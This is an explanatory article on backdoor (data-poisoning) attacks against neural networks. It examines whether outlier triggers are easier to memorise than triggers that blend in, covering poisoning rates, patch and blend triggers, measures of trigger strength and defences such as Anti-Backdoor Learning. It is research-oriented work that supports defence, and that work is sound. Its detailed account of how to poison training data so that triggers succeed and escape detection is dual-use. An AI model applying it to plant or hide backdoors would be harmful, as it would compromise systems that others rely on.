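# Shortcut learning in backdoor attacks: are triggers that blend in harder for neural networks to memorise than outlier triggers?

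## What are backdoor triggers, and when is one an outlier?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker has chosen whenever an input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen answer is the target class. In most of the attacks researchers have studied, the attacker puts a few doctored examples in the training data, and the model learns the backdoor along with its intended task. Such attacks exist for image and text classifiers, speech recognition, reinforcement-learning agents and networks that process graphs.

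It is not obvious why a few examples should be enough to teach a network a backdoor. One explanation is that the trigger is a shortcut, an easy feature that happens to predict the label. If so, it matters whether a pattern unlike anything else in the data is easier to learn than one that resembles ordinary inputs.

### A poisoned dataset, step by step

A training set might contain 10,000 labelled photographs of animals, 1,000 for each of ten kinds. An attacker picks 100 photographs that do not show dogs, pastes a small red square into the corner of each, and changes their labels to "dog". The attacker leaves the other 9,900 photographs and the training procedure unchanged. The 100 altered photographs are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training data, here 1%, is the poisoning rate. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives 1% as a typical rate.

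Whoever trains the model then trains it as usual, adjusting its weights to minimise its average error over all 10,000 pairs of photograph and label. The 100 photographs with a red square are not flagged. A model that classifies by the animal alone disagrees with the labels on those 100. A model that also learns the rule "red square means dog" matches those labels and makes no extra errors elsewhere, because no other photograph contains a red square.

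Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, write the same procedure as a mixture of two distributions:

μ_poisoned = (1 − ρ) · μ_clean + ρ · μ_backdoor

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, μ_clean is the distribution of unpoisoned examples, and μ_backdoor is the distribution of clean inputs that the attacker has shifted by a fixed amount η (the trigger) and relabelled as the target class. The learner is trained only on samples from the mixture.

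Two numbers describe the result, both computed on photographs not used in training. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, 200 of each kind. If the model labels 1,880 of the unaltered photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. Someone then pastes the red square onto the 1,800 that do not show dogs. If the model labels 1,764 of those as dogs, the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. The photographs of dogs are excluded because a model with no backdoor would label them as dogs too. Such a model will also mistake a few cats with the red square for dogs, so the baseline ASR is a little above zero.

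The attacker needs both numbers to be high. A model with poor clean accuracy would fail the first check its owner ran.

Some attackers add stamped copies and leave the originals in place. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker stamps only examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

### Patches and blends

Research on backdoor triggers began with Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who imagined in *BadNets* that a customer pays an outside company to train a network and the company cheats. They first tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. They took a random share of the training images, added copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, gave the copies a false label and retrained the network. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. On clean images, the backdoored networks'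 error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% error of an honest network. On images with the added pixel, they failed to give the false label at most 0.09% of the time, an ASR above 99.9%.

They then tested traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, with a real Post-it on it, as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

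Gu and colleagues reported success on digits when stamped images made up 10% of the training set, but far fewer can be enough. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a BadNets patch and measured an ASR of 100%.

Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less to work with. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip in extra examples. One of their methods mixes a whole image faintly into the input instead of pasting a patch on it:

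x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

where x is the original photograph, k the pattern (a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise) and α the blend ratio. At α = 0.02 the poisoned photograph is 98% original. They tried this on a face-recognition network with about 600,000 training images of 1,283 people. With 115 poisoned samples at α = 0.02, the ASR was 37% when they blended the cartoon into the test photographs at α = 0.1, and 83% when they used α = 0.2. With 577 poisoned samples the two figures were 93% and 99.9%. Clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the honest network's 97.83%.

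The 37% and 83% figures come from the same poisoning recipe and differ only in the strength of the trigger at test time. ASR therefore depends on that strength as well as on how well the network has learned the trigger, and comparisons between triggers can easily mix up the two.

### Why a trigger resembles a shortcut

The word "shortcut" comes from work on neural network failures that involve no attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well on grass but not on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so the networks could use the grass to identify them. Relying on the background can also lead a network to label an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data, but fails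 when the data change in a way that should not matter.

For backdoors, a slightly looser definition works better. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data and is easy to learn, but is not what the task is about. The red square fits this definition. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the link between backdoors and shortcuts explicit, listing deliberate data poisoning among the ways misleading correlations get into a dataset.

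The red square is not exactly like grass, though. Grass appears in most cow pictures, so a network that relies on it does well on ordinary test data. The red square appears in only 100 of the 1,100 photographs labelled "dog", about 9%, and in no clean test photographs, so it is useless for recognising most dogs. But every training photograph with a red square is labelled "dog", so the square predicts the label with certainty when it is present. A network might learn grass instead of the cow, but it can learn both the square and the dog, which is what the attacker wants.

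### Three things called "stealthy"

Attack papers have long competed to make triggers stealthy, and the word covers at least three properties.

In the most familiar sense, a trigger blends in when a person does not notice it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) proposed a trigger that bends the image very slightly and tested it on people. The testers misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% of images with a patch and 1.4% of images with a blended pattern. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks, classifies blended triggers as "invisible", although the testers in *WaNet* caught nearly all of them. Both could be right, because the pattern's visibility depends on the blend ratio.

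A trigger can also be stealthy in a statistical sense, when the inputs that carry it fall where clean inputs are common. This is the sense that matters for outliers. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, give it a workable definition for triggers attached to graphs. A trigger g is in-distribution if

f_o(g) < τ

where f_o is the anomaly score from an outlier detector and τ is a threshold that one sets for each dataset. An outlier trigger is one that scores above the threshold.

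On this definition, a trigger is an outlier only relative to a particular detector and threshold. The bright pixel in *BadNets* is an example. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every clean image, so a detector that examined that corner would easily flag the pixel, but one that added up differences over the whole image would barely register a change to one pixel in 784. Tajalli and colleagues met the same problem with small patches, which score low on total pixel change but high on the largest change to any single pixel. Chen and colleagues tried a crude whole-image detector on two of their attacks. It discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image and caught none of the poisoned samples. This is weak evidence that the triggers were in-distribution, because distance from the average image is a poor guide to what faces look like.

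The third property concerns what happens inside the trained network. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of internal values, called a representation, and the network bases its answer on the last one. A trigger is stealthy in this sense if triggered inputs do not form a separate cluster in that last representation. Many defences assume that such a cluster exists and look for it. Khaddaj and colleagues call this assumption "latent separability" and note that attackers who know about it can violate it.

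A trigger can be invisible to people and still be an outlier. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) converted images into their spatial frequencies, where slow changes of colour are low frequencies and sharp edges and fine grain are high ones. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Every trigger they examined left excess energy at high frequencies, including one designed to be invisible. A detector working on the frequencies caught 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images with the invisible trigger, but only 90.5% of those with a visible white square. Its overall accuracy on the invisible trigger, 98.85% on a half-clean test set, implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean images. The same approach applied to raw pixels caught 56% of the invisible triggers. Strictly speaking, the detector was a trained classifier and not an outlier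 detector, because Zeng and colleagues had trained it to recognise several kinds of artificial damage to images, though none of the triggers in the test.

Their result fits poorly with Zhang and Dai's suggestion that image triggers commonly blend in already, because small patches and imperceptible perturbations keep the altered image close to the original. An image can be close to its original and still be unlike natural images in general.

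A trigger can also be plainly visible and still belong in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Hats are a rare but legitimate part of ImageNet, although the researchers acknowledge that the pasted ones looked only somewhat realistic. In their other example, adding a tennis ball to a test picture can make a network trained on the unedited dataset answer "tennis ball". They argue from such cases that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger cannot be distinguished from any other feature.

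Stealth in the representation does not track either of the other two kinds of stealth. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that triggers that are invisible in the image can stand out in the representation even more than an ordinary patch or blend. Tajalli and colleagues examined both the image and the representation for ten attacks on four image datasets, and their summary by type of attack shows how poorly stealth in one corresponds to stealth in the other.

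| Type of attack | Change to the image | Separation in the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or blend (BadNets, Blend) | low to mixed | high |
| Imperceptible (WaNet, BppAttack) | low | mixed |
| Adaptive (designed to avoid a separate cluster) | mixed | low |
| Clean-label (Narcissus, Grond) | high | low to mixed |

Clean-label attacks change the image the most but leave rather little trace in the representation, while patches and blends change the image less and leave more of a trace.

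Visibility and rarity are properties of the input and can be measured before training, but separation in the representation, the last column, depends on what the network has learned. A network that never learned the trigger may not separate triggered inputs from clean ones, so a failed attack can look stealthy. Tajalli and colleagues warn about this, and one adaptive patch they tested reached an ASR of only 3% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. It is therefore partly circular to ask whether triggers that blend in within the representation are harder to learn. It is more useful to ask this about triggers that are in-distribution as inputs.

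### The claim

The idea that some triggers are easier to learn than others goes back at least to Chen and colleagues. With 57 poisoned samples, a faintly blended pair of purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, while a large pair of black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues guessed that the sunglasses were easier to associate with the target label because they covered more of the face. This explanation is about size, and a large trigger isn't necessarily an outlier.

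Zhang and Dai claim that graph networks memorise rare, outlier triggers more easily than in-distribution ones. Memorising a trigger means learning its link to the target class so that the link holds on new inputs. An attacker who makes the trigger blend in therefore breaks this shortcut and, other things being equal, makes the attack less successful.

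## Why would a network treat a trigger as a shortcut?

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that in ordinary training, a network receives pictures and labels but no information on what defines each class, so the grass behind a cow may predict the label nearly as well as the cow does. Which feature the network uses depends on how well each one predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

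### Predictive and easy to extract

A network can favour a feature that is easy to learn over one that predicts the label better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data whose features they could rank by simplicity. They counted the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six.

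In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, each example had a single simple coordinate that predicted the label 95% of the time and many seven-band coordinates that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the seven-band coordinates alone reached 100% test accuracy, so they could learn them. When the simple coordinate was included, test accuracy was only 94 to 95%, and shuffling its values among the test examples reduced accuracy to chance level, 50%. The networks had relied entirely on the less accurate feature because it was simpler, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

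The same happened with images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

"Simple" is a narrow idea, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, replaced it with a broader one. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label, from its availability, which covers whatever makes a network use the feature more than its statistics justify. In their main experiments they controlled availability by amplification. Each input is a sum

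x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

where z_s and z_c are the values of a shortcut feature and a core feature, w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and α_s and α_c set how large each feature is in the input. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times larger, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

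The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in varying sizes, and the colour of each shape helped predict the class. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied too much on the circle when it was the larger shape, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

Amplifying a trigger, for example by raising the blend ratio, makes it more available and also moves the poisoned inputs further from clean ones. This makes it easy to mistake an effect of the trigger's strength for an effect of its rarity. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the shortcut is amplified but not rare, because every training example contains it. An outlier detector fitted to those data would not flag the shortcut, yet the networks relied on it.

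All this evidence comes from constructed data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a "feature", which leads researchers to use datasets where they can define the features themselves. The cause of the bias is also in dispute, though for backdoors the bias itself matters more than its cause. Shah and colleagues present it as a tendency of gradient descent, but *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a competing view that it comes from how a network is parameterised, since networks with random, untrained weights already show it.

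### What makes a trigger easy to learn

A patch trigger has the same pixels in the same place in every poisoned sample, while a dog's appearance varies with breed, pose and lighting. A single filter matched to the red square, followed by a threshold, would detect it, whereas recognising a dog takes many layers. On Shah and colleagues' measure, the square needs about one linear piece. The square also predicts the target label every time it appears.

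However, the simple features in those experiments appeared in every example, while the red square appears in only 1%. Simplicity bias explains why the square is easy to learn, but not why the network learns it at all when the ordinary features of animals already account for nearly all the labels.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out what poisoning adds in a model small enough to solve exactly. It is a single artificial neuron:

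f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second depends on the square of the input's component along a direction u, so it can detect inputs that are extreme in that direction. The clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts it along the trigger direction with strength α, and gives it the other label.

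Without poison, training sets β to zero and the detector is absent. With a little poison, and with u aligned to the trigger, training gives approximately

β ≈ −π · A² · (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²))

where S measures how far apart the two classes are and A is the size of the trigger's shift. Both are in units of the spread within each class. On a triggered input the squared term multiplies β by a further A², so the detector pushes the answer towards the target class by an amount proportional to π · A⁴. A purely linear classifier manages only π · A². The trigger strength needed for a given ASR therefore grows as π^(−1/4) when the poisoned share shrinks, compared with π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier. If the attacker cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100, the linear classifier requires a trigger ten times stronger, and the neuron with a detector requires one about 3.2 times stronger.

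Seddik and Seddik's result is idealised because they fix u at the best direction for detecting the trigger. When they let gradient descent choose u, it reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of the best possible overlap. Their check on image data is also less realistic because the trained neurons learned from random samples of Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, rather than from the images themselves. Still, the model shows how a network can learn a separate detector for the trigger with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that shortcut bias requires nonlinearity.

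### Competition between features

The reason to learn the square comes from the poisoned samples themselves. With the usual logistic loss and two classes, the push that one example gives to the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^m)

where m is the margin, meaning the network's score for the label minus its score for the other class. Suppose a network has already learned to recognise cats and dogs, and an attacker has relabelled a cat with a red square as "dog". The network's margin on this picture might be −5, and the push is then 0.993, close to the maximum. Suppose instead that the square is on an ordinary picture of a dog, correctly labelled. The margin might be +5 and the push 0.007, roughly 150 times smaller. The dog already explains the label, so this picture does little to teach the network about the square.

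Features compete in this sense because they share one error signal, so once one feature has reduced the error on an example, little is left to train the others. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier theory by Pezeshki and others (2021) in which minimising the loss captures only some of the predictive features. Relabelled samples favour the trigger because their natural features no longer match their labels. The network could still fit each of the 100 pictures individually, but that would take 100 separate adjustments, whereas all 100 pictures push the weights for the red square in the same direction.

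Clean-label attacks provide a test, because the natural features in their poisoned examples agree with the label. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of adding a trigger to examples that are easy or hard for a network to classify. They used the existing Narcissus trigger and 25 poisoned samples from CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate over three runs was 13% with easy samples, 56% with random ones and 90% with hard ones.

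The kind of trigger and the number of samples were the same each time, so ASR cannot depend on the trigger alone. A comparison of outlier and in-distribution triggers therefore has to use similar examples for both, or any difference in ASR may come from the examples. In this experiment, the hard samples were unusual because their underlying pictures differed from the rest of their class.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result as competition between an image's content and the trigger, with the network falling back on the trigger when it cannot classify a hard sample by its content. Another possible explanation is that a trigger learned on hard examples transfers better to the test, because hard examples of the target class may resemble other classes, and ASR is measured on images from other classes. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and both may be true.

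The size of the effect varies greatly between datasets. With a BadNets patch on 5% of the target class in CIFAR-10, choosing hard samples instead of random ones raised the ASR of a ResNet-18 from 31% to between 76% and 90%, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues identified the hard samples. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the ASR was 5.7% with random samples and at most 10.4% with hard ones. Competition influences how well a network learns a trigger, but choosing hard samples does not guarantee that the attack succeeds.

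Part of a network can also fail to learn a trigger early in training but learn it later. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a network with a shallow branch beside its deep one. The shallow branch fits the trigger first and reduces the error on the poisoned samples, which leaves the deep branch with almost no signal to learn the backdoor from. Without further intervention, the deep branch still memorises the trigger as training approaches convergence. Measurements of learning speed therefore need careful interpretation, because a network that learns a trigger slowly may still learn it eventually.

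### Looking for the shortcut inside the network

If backdoors are shortcuts, a backdoored network might resemble other networks that have learned shortcuts. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) look for this resemblance using topology, the mathematics of connectedness and holes. They treat each neuron as a point and place two neurons close together when their activity is strongly correlated across many inputs. They join all neurons within a distance ε of each other, gradually increase ε, and record when loops of connected neurons appear and when they fill in. The range of ε over which a loop survives is its persistence. They interpret highly persistent loops as signs of a shortcut path.

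For backdoors they trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 and 70 more for each of eight attacks. Results for five of the attacks show the range:

| Training data | ASR | Average persistence of the top five loops |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.099 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 98.6% | 0.108 |
| Blended | 83.8% | 0.119 |
| ISSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 99.9% | 0.155 |
| BadNets | 97.3% | 0.176 |
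| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 99.8% | 0.195 |

Every attack raised average persistence, but the standard deviations are about 0.03, so individual networks overlap. The gap between WaNet and clean training is less than two standard errors, even with 70 networks in each group. Persistence doesn't follow ASR, since the networks learned WaNet's trigger almost perfectly yet show next to no topological trace of it. It also doesn't separate visible triggers from invisible ones, since ISSBA scores well above Blended.

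The comparison with other shortcuts is weaker still. Dolatabadi and colleagues also examined face classifiers biased by gender and networks trained on "unlearnable" data, which consists of images with tiny perturbations that stop a network from learning anything useful. The biased classifiers had higher persistence than fairer ones for all ten attributes tested. All six kinds of unlearnable data raised average persistence in ResNet-18 networks, but four of the six lowered it in DenseNet-121 networks. The study used a different persistence measure for the unlearnable data than for the backdoors and biased classifiers, so those results cannot be compared directly with the other two sets. None of the comparisons includes networks that learned an additional legitimate rule, so the loops might appear with any strong extra feature. The results fit the view that a backdoor is a shortcut but add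 little support for it.

### How strong is a feature?

Classical statistical methods can catch planted data points because they assume the clean data follows a certain kind of distribution, such as one close to a Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger cannot be told apart from a natural feature such as a hat.

Their argument rests on examples, not a formal proof, and applies only to someone who knows nothing about the data. In practice one may know quite a lot, such as how much energy natural images have at high frequencies. But the argument does show that being a trigger is not a visible property of a pattern, so they looked for a property tied to what the pattern does in training.

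They treat a feature as a function φ that returns 1 if an input contains it and 0 otherwise. They train networks on many random subsets of the data and define g_φ(k) as the average output on a held-out example with the feature, over all subsets that contain exactly k examples with it. The output is the margin for the labelled class. The strength of the feature is

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

If networks trained with 10 red-square pictures give "dog" an average margin of 0.5 on a new red-square picture, and networks trained with 11 give it 0.8, the strength at k = 10 is 0.3. The test picture is never among the training pictures, so the strength measures an association that carries over to new inputs, which is what trigger memorisation means here. The definition does not depend on how unusual the feature looks.

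Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the trigger φ_p is the strongest feature of its size in the dataset:

s_φp(α · p) ≥ δ + s_φ(α · p)

for every other feature φ that occurs in the same number p of training examples. Here α is the fraction of the data in each random subset, and δ is a positive gap. They justify this by the attack's success. The margin for the target class must be low with no poisoned samples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. That much is sound, but it does not follow that the curve is steep at α · p, where the assumption needs it to be.

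They tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. Knowing which samples were poisoned, they estimated how strongly the trigger affected each training example and checked whether this picked out the poisoned ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, for which guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven settings and 60.9% in the eighth, where 5% of the data was poisoned and relabelled.

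That failure occurred because the networks had already learned the trigger completely. With half of the data in each subset, a network still trained on about 1,250 poisoned images, so one more made no difference and the trigger had a strength of almost zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues reduced the subsets to 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. A trigger's strength depends on the number of examples, and a very effective trigger can look weak if that number is too high.

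A defender does not know which samples are poisoned, so they must search for the group with the greatest strength. The scores from this search were less accurate, with AUROCs from 74% to 96%, but still useful. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training data (a fifth in one setting) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

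In the first setting, the trigger was strong even though its samples did not stand out to a defence that looks for clusters in the representation. That defence left accuracy on triggered images at about 20%, so the attack still worked, while the strength-based method restored it to 85%. However, a defence called Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes only that poisoned samples do not help a network classify clean ones, did slightly better than the strength-based method in six of the eight settings. Successful detection therefore does not prove that the trigger was the strongest feature.

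Direct tests of the strongest-feature assumption by other groups are hard to find. Seddik and Seddik list it among earlier theories and point out that it does not give the trade-off between the number of poisoned samples and the strength of the trigger. They do not test it, but their formulas say something about it. When poison is rare and the trigger is large, the ASR in their model is

Φ(−S + C · πA⁴ / (4 + πA⁴)), with C = (1 + 2S²)/S

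where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One can read the expression inside Φ as the network's output on triggered inputs, and its rate of change with π then plays the part of feature strength. That rate is 4C · A⁴ / (4 + πA⁴)². It starts at C · A⁴/4 and falls towards zero as poison accumulates, which is the saturation that Khaddaj and colleagues ran into.

The factor A⁴ favours Zhang and Dai's claim. A is the trigger's shift relative to the natural spread of clean data in the same direction. A trigger that moves inputs further outside the clean range is therefore a stronger feature, and doubling A multiplies its initial strength by 16. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are easier to implant along directions in which clean data vary a lot, but their formula implies the opposite. The support is limited to one neuron and Gaussian data, and how far it extends depends on how the density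 of clean data affects learning more generally.

Outside that model, a common feature can be a strong shortcut, and a rare one can be weak. Tennis balls, for example, are an ordinary feature of ImageNet but can still act as a trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports similar "natural backdoors" in unpoisoned language models for program code. Certain tokens were statistically associated with a label, and removing one of them from a trigger weakened it far more than removing other tokens did.

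An outlier trigger is not necessarily a shortcut either. A bizarre pattern that appears equally often with every label doesn't help a network predict the label. Even a consistent link to the target class may not be enough. Tajalli and colleagues found that clean-label triggers, including Narcissus, change the image more than patches or blends do, yet Narcissus reached an attack success rate of only 13% on easy samples. The outlier claim holds only if triggers become stronger features as they move away from the clean data, when they have the same link to the label and appear on similar examples in equal numbers.

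## What does it mean to memorise a trigger, and how is it measured?

In machine learning, memorising an example usually means fitting that one example. A network that has memorised a mislabelled photograph repeats the wrong label for that photograph, but what it learned does not carry over to other pictures. The claim about outlier triggers concerns a different kind of memory, a link between the trigger and the target class that holds on inputs outside the training set. A network can have the first kind without the second, and some common measurements do not distinguish them.

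### Two networks that fit the same poison

Suppose two networks train on the 10,000 animal photographs from earlier, 100 of which carry a red square and the false label "dog". Both learn to label all 100 as dogs, and both have a clean accuracy of 94%. Network A has learned the red square, while Network B relies instead on an unusual detail in each poisoned photograph, such as a broken fence behind one cat or a torn ear on another.

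| Photographs labelled "dog" | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 poisoned samples | 100 | 100 |
| The same 100 with the square removed | 2 | 98 |
| 1,800 new photographs with the square added | 1,764 (98%) | 18 (1%) |

Training loss reflects only the first row, where the networks are identical. Network B's ASR of 1% is no higher than that of a network without a backdoor. The networks differ in the second row, which uses only the training pictures. Removing the square from these pictures restores nearly all of Network A's correct answers but almost none of Network B's.

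Real networks can fall between these extremes. One might learn a rule that works only when the square is on a dark background, and fit the poisoned photographs with light backgrounds individually. It would give every poisoned training sample the attacker's label and still have an ASR of perhaps 50%.

Trigger memorisation here means what Network A does. A language model does the same when it learns a text element repeated across its poisoned samples. Theorists also write about memorisation capacity, which is roughly the room a model has for fitting labels that the task itself does not explain. Both networks need some of this capacity.

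### How quickly the network fits the poison

One measure of memorisation is how fast the loss on the poisoned samples falls during training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks separately and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned samples over the epochs, or passes through the training data. For all nine attacks, the poisoned loss initially fell faster than the clean loss, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs.

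The gap was narrower for the other three attacks, SIG, FC and LBA. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the image. It is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned samples also have natural features that match the label. FC and LBA target the network's internal representation.

Li and colleagues attribute the speed of backdoor learning to the backdoor being the easier task. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the single target class, which should make the updates from poisoned samples more concentrated than those from clean ones.

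Li and colleagues also conclude that the stronger the attack, the faster its loss falls. For a BadNets patch, the loss did fall faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%. Across different attacks, strength and speed are less closely related. The loss fell slowly for FC, which had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the nine attacks, 88.5%, but it also fell slowly for SIG and LBA, which still ended with ASRs above 99%.

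Some BadNets runs in *BackdoorBench* are a sharper exception, because the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss and the final attack success rate was still high. Wu and colleagues found that poisoned loss usually fell faster than clean loss, and that it fell faster at higher poisoning rates and with stronger triggers.

The speed gap can help a defender find poisoned images, but it is not enough on its own. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with a BadNets patch, then selected the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. Only 26% of those 500 images were poisoned, compared with the 10% that a random choice would give, because by then the network had learned many clean images just as well.

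The defence, also called Anti-Backdoor Learning, maintains the gap in loss between clean and poisoned examples. During the first 20 epochs, whenever the loss on an example drops below 0.5, the training step pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean examples stays around this level, while the loss on poisoned examples falls too fast to be held there. With this change, all 500 selected images were poisoned.

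The network then trains on the full dataset for 60 more epochs. In the last 20 epochs, training lowers the loss on the other images and raises it on the 500 selected ones, which breaks the link between trigger and class. Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7% and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%.

The results for individual attacks do not follow learning speed:

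| Attack | Poisoned loss after two epochs | ASR without defence | ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | almost zero | 100% | 3.0% |
| Blend (blended pattern) | almost zero | 100% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | almost zero | 100% | 18.5% |
| SIG (clean-label wave) | higher | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| FC (representation) | higher | 88.5% | 0.1% |
| LBA (representation) | higher | 99.1% | 0.1% |

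The defence almost completely removed the three slower attacks, which should have survived best if fast learning were what exposed a trigger to it. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is harder to isolate and unlearn because its pattern mixes with the background and looks like a natural artefact, which clean images can also contain. This resembles the idea of an in-distribution trigger, but their Blend pattern consisted of random pixels, which are not typical of photographs. The result concerns how hard a trigger is to remove rather than how hard it is to learn, and the undefended network had learned Blend perfectly.

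We also can't tell Network A from Network B by their loss on the poisoned samples. The evidence that these networks had learned a rule is their high attack success rates (ASRs), since the loss curves alone would not show it.

### How the backdoor grows as poison is added

Another approach measures loss on new inputs that carry the trigger, and varies how much the poison counts in training. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, give the poisoned samples a weight b and choose the model's parameters w to minimise

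L_clean(w) + b · L_poison(w) + λ · Ω(w)

The first two terms are the losses on the clean and poisoned training samples. The last term is a regularisation penalty on large weights, which keeps the model simple, and λ sets its strength. At b = 0 the poisoned samples have no effect on training, and at b = 1 each counts as much as a clean one. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs as b rises from 0 to 1.

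The slope of this curve at b = 0 describes how the model responds to the first trace of poison:

dL_test/db = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_poison

Here g_poison is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned training samples, g_test is the gradient of the loss on triggered test inputs, and H is the curvature of the training objective. The product −H⁻¹ · g_poison is the direction the model's parameters move when the poisoned samples are given slightly more weight in training. Multiplying by g_test gives the effect of that movement on the loss for triggered test inputs.

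The loss falls steeply when the weight changes that fit the poisoned samples also help with new triggered inputs. If a model could fit each poisoned sample only by using features peculiar to that sample, the two gradients would overlap little and the slope would be close to zero. The slope therefore measures the kind of memorisation seen in Network A. Stronger regularisation increases the curvature, so the weights move less and the loss curve is flatter.

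Cinà and colleagues computed these curves for logistic and ridge classifiers and support vector machines. Each model learned to separate two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs, from 1,500 training examples. The curves were steeper when the researchers poisoned more of the samples (1%, 10% or 20%) or used weaker regularisation. Doubling the side length of a patch, or raising the maximum intensity of a pattern spread over the whole image from 10 to 75, also made the models learn the backdoor faster.

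These triggers differ in size and intensity, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a trigger's strength from that of its rarity. Separating them would require triggers of equal strength but different rarity.

Across a wide range of regularisation settings, the models classified clean inputs accurately but barely learned the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to the extra complexity a model needs to learn a backdoor. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the trigger, and strong regularisation penalises such growth. A support vector machine with a flexible curved boundary could learn the trigger without much growth. The range of safe settings shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible.

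The difference in success between two triggers depends on the model as well as on the triggers. In a strongly regularised model, a weak trigger might fail where a strong one succeeds, while a more flexible model learns both.

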